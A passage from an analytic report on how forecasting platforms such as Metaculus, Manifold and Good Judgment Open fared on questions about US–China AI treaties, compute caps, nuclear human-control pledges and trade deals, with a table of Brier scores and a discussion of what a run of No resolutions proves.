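The deadline for the China question passed at the end of 2023, and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear decisions with Biden in Lima ten and a half months later. China's public position in the meantime was misleading. In September 2024 it did not sign a pledge on human control that about 60 countries adopted at a summit in South Korea, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association now counts all five of the treaty's recognised nuclear powers as having made some such commitment, though they have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

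Both 1% forecasts were right about the deadline, but something close to the event followed within two and a half years. Similarly, official talks took place in Geneva about two years after the dialogue question closed. Modest agreements have often been reached after the questions about them resolved No. The treaties and compute caps in this set of questions have not happened, even after the deadlines.

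### Questions with a lower bar

Good Judgment Open has closed several questions about US–China relations whose answers were uncertain. In its *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), 25 people forecast which of four periods would include the next deal on tariffs or export controls. A joint statement counted if both governments acknowledged it. The crowd gave 51% to a deal before 25 July 2025, 35% to the eight weeks after that, 11% to the following eight and 3% to anything later. The question opened on 30 May, and the deal came on 11 June.

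Two others were about when Trump and Xi would next meet. In Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump and Xi Jinping next meet in person* (2025), 128 people gave a 7% chance that they would meet before July 2025, and they did not. In a second Good Judgment Open question, opened that July after they had reportedly agreed by phone to meet, 52 people gave an 88% chance of a meeting before 2026. They met at the end of October.

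The table lists the closed questions with the latest available forecast for each. Some of the Manifold prices may date from well before the deadline.

| What had to happen | Platform | Forecast | People | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue covering emerging technologies, first half of 2022 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | 80 | No | 0.0001 |
| Both countries party to an AI treaty before 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | 22 | No | 0.0001 |
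| Both countries sign an AI treaty before 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | 19 | No treaty | 0.0001 |
| US–China AI treaty, if the US bans TikTok or forces its sale | Metaculus | 1% | 11 | No | 0.0001 |
| US–China AI treaty, if the US does neither | Metaculus | 5% | 11 | Annulled | – |
| US caps total compute before 2026 | Metaculus | 0.1% | 80 | No | 0.000001 |
| Same | Manifold | 1.5% | 15 | No cap | 0.0002 |
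| US restricts Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | Metaculus | 1% | 48 | No | 0.0001 |
| US commits to legal limits on large training runs by January 2025 | Manifold | 5% | 80 | No | 0.0025 |
| US or China enacts a training moratorium by end of 2024 | Manifold | 19% | – | No moratorium | 0.0361 |
| Autonomous weapons treaty by 23 March 2025 | Manifold | 29% | 9 | No treaty | 0.0841 |
| Global AI watchdog in London by January 2026 | Manifold | 8% | – | No watchdog | 0.0064 |
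| China accepts voluntary compute caps by end of 2025 | Manifold | 1% | – | No caps | 0.0001 |
| US nuclear review affirms human control by 2024 | Metaculus | 78% | 41 | Yes | 0.0484 |
| China affirms human control by 2024 | Metaculus | 1% | 78 | No | 0.0001 |
| Russia affirms human control by 2024 | Metaculus | 1% | 79 | No | 0.0001 |
| Another nuclear-armed state affirms human control by 2024 | Metaculus | – | 77 | No | – |
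| Next US–China trade agreement before 25 July 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 51% | 25 | Yes | 0.2401 |
| Trump and Xi meet before July 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 7% | 128 | No | 0.0049 |
| Trump and Xi meet before 2026 | Good Judgment Open | 88% | 52 | Yes | 0.0144 |
| US–China trade deal before June 2025 | Manifold | – | 105 | Annulled | – |

### How much a run of Nos can prove

Suppose one forecaster says 1% on every question and another says 5%, and 20 independent questions all end No. The first forecaster thought each No had a 99% chance and the second thought 95%, so the evidence favours the first by

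(0.99 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.3 to 1.

Someone who started out thinking the 1% and 5% forecasters were equally likely to be right would end up about 70% confident in the 1% forecaster. It takes 73 Nos in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the 1% forecaster. A single Yes favours the 5% forecaster by 5 to 1, which cancels out about 39 Nos.

The actual record is much shorter. The first thirteen rows of the table, on talks, treaties and limits, cover only nine separate events once duplicates and the annulled question are removed, and some of those overlap. Even nine independent questions all resolving No would favour the 1% forecaster by less than 1.5 to 1.

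Twenty No resolutions in a row favour a forecaster who said 1% each time over one who said 20% by about 70 to 1. The record is therefore decent evidence against forecasts that gave a treaty or cap a 20% chance each time, but almost none about whether the true chance was 1% or 5%. That difference matters for policy, since a government might prepare for something with a 5% chance and ignore something with a 1% chance.

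One question on which forecasters disagree widely can give more evidence about who is more accurate than a dozen that they all expect to resolve No. If one forecaster gives a new dialogue a 30% chance and another gives it 60%, a Yes favours the second by 2 to 1 and a No favours the first by 1.75 to 1. It would take about 14 to 17 questions resolving No to get evidence that strong for a forecaster who gives each 1% over one who gives each 5%.

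Metaculus' own scores on the "party to" treaty question show the same problem. The baseline score rewards accuracy compared with a coin toss. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

averaged over the life of the question. Saying 50% throughout earns 0 and being certain of the right answer earns 100. The Metaculus crowd earned 98.2 for the 2025 date, as much as a steady forecast of 1.2% would have earned.

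The peer score compares the crowd with the individual forecasters. The crowd scored 1.0 here, which means it gave No about 1% more probability, in relative terms, than a typical participant did. That is roughly 98.8% against 97.8%, so a typical participant put the chance of a treaty at about 2%. Hardly anyone disagreed, so the best forecaster could gain almost nothing over the rest.

For the question about China's promise on nuclear weapons, the crowd's baseline score was 80.1 and its peer score 16.3. By the same formulas, these correspond to a constant forecast of 13% for the crowd and about 26% for a typical participant. For Russia, the scores were 81.3 and 19.9, or about 12% and 28%. Combining the forecasts helped on both questions. But the table shows each crowd's final forecast of 1%, which makes the crowds look much surer than they were for most of the two years. A constant 13% has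 a Brier score of about 0.017, more than 150 times the score in the table.

### Good judgement or short deadlines?

If good judgement explains the record, the crowds should beat a rule that ignores the news. One such rule is to assume that a US–China treaty has a constant 3.7% chance per year, the rate implied by the Metaculus crowd's June 2026 forecast for a limit on frontier AI, and to lower the forecast as the 2025 deadline approaches. A forecaster using this rule from 12 March 2024, when the question opened, would have started at about 3% and earned a baseline score of 97.8, compared with the crowd's 98.2.

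Even someone who assumed 8.3% a year, the rate behind the more optimistic "signed by" forecasts for the period up to 2030, would have scored about 95. So people who disagree by a factor of two about the chance of a treaty get nearly the same score when the deadline is ten months away.

Forecasts taken just before a question closes also make the crowds look better. By then, only days remain for anything to happen, and No is the likely answer to almost any question about what governments will sign in a given week. A question with a 2035 deadline can't resolve No until 2035, so for the next few years the Nos in the record will come mostly from questions with short deadlines, however good the crowds are at longer ones.

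Open Philanthropy (2023) directly tested the effect of time on forecasts of AI progress. It had commissioned 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, enough to compare crowds of different sizes and forecasts with different horizons. There are too few questions about AI agreements to do the same.

Questions that resolved Yes are better evidence of judgement, because a forecaster who always expected no change would have got them all wrong. The crowds gave a 78% chance to the American nuclear review, 88% to a Trump–Xi meeting and 51% to the correct period for the trade deal. Some participants knew more than others about the trade deal. The most accurate had a relative Brier score of −0.459, a lead about 86 times as large as that of the best participant on the 2022 dialogue question.

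However, these events were easier to predict than an AI treaty. The American review was forthcoming, and the government preparing it had already made the promise jointly with Britain and France. Trump and Xi had reportedly agreed to meet. The United States and China had issued a joint statement on trade on 12 May, less than three weeks before the trade question opened. Forecasters who can read signs like these may have no advantage in predicting a treaty that nobody has begun to negotiate.

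Short deadlines explain most of the No resolutions on treaties and limits, and the record is consistent with good judgement but isn't much evidence of it. Forecasters did badly on the one AI agreement they could have seen coming. The May 2026 contract was priced at 8% days before it ended at 100 cents, which gives a Brier score of about 0.85, more than six times the combined score of all thirteen rows on talks, treaties and limits. The traders had some excuse, because the contract required an announcement by a set date.

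### Annulled and disputed questions

Annulment removes some of the forecasts that would have been most useful to check. In a conditional question, only the half whose condition comes true gets a score. On the TikTok question described earlier, Metaculus scored the 1% forecast of a treaty if there was a ban or forced sale and annulled the 5% forecast of a treaty if there was neither.

This doesn't show whether the 11 forecasters were right that a TikTok ban made a treaty less likely, because the annulled forecasts depended on a condition that wasn't met.

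The problem is worse when the condition is unlikely, as with the annulled Metaculus forecast of AI progress under American compute restrictions. As long as governments impose no compute caps, forecasts of what a cap would do will keep being annulled, and forecasters will have no track record on the subject that matters most for deciding whether to impose one.

Disputes over wording also left some forecasts without a result. In May 2025 the United States and China issued a joint statement on trade. The rules of a Manifold market on a trade deal before June required the text to appear on official websites in both countries and excluded negotiations that were "ongoing or announced but not finalized". One trader called for an "objective YES". Another preferred annulment because Polymarket had resolved the same question differently, and this trader found that resolution reasonable. On 14 May the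 market's creator announced that it would be annulled, which left 105 traders without a result.

A Polymarket contract on a trade deal by the end of 2025 had looser rules. Both governments had to announce a finalised agreement, but it did not have to take effect, and an "overwhelming consensus of credible reporting" could confirm it. The last trades that Struct lists were at 99.9 cents, which is consistent with a Yes resolution. Deciding what counts as an agreement is likely to be harder for AI, because the two governments can't always agree on what to call one.

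### People and AI forecasters

Metaculus has let bots forecast alongside people on at least two questions close to this subject. In Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025), 100 forecasters, bots included, gave a 35% chance that such engagement would increase in 2025. In Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), 84 forecasters gave a 43% chance that the forecast on another Metaculus question, about a new international AI safety organisation, would be above 52% eight days later. The question resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.18.

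Both questions were open for a single day, and both headline figures were unweighted combinations of human and bot forecasts, so they can't show whether the bots did better or worse than the people. A fairer comparison would need separate human and bot forecasts on the same agreement question, made on the same day. Manifold's question on a shared US–China safety benchmark doesn't allow this comparison, because it had an automated estimate of 7% but no human forecast.
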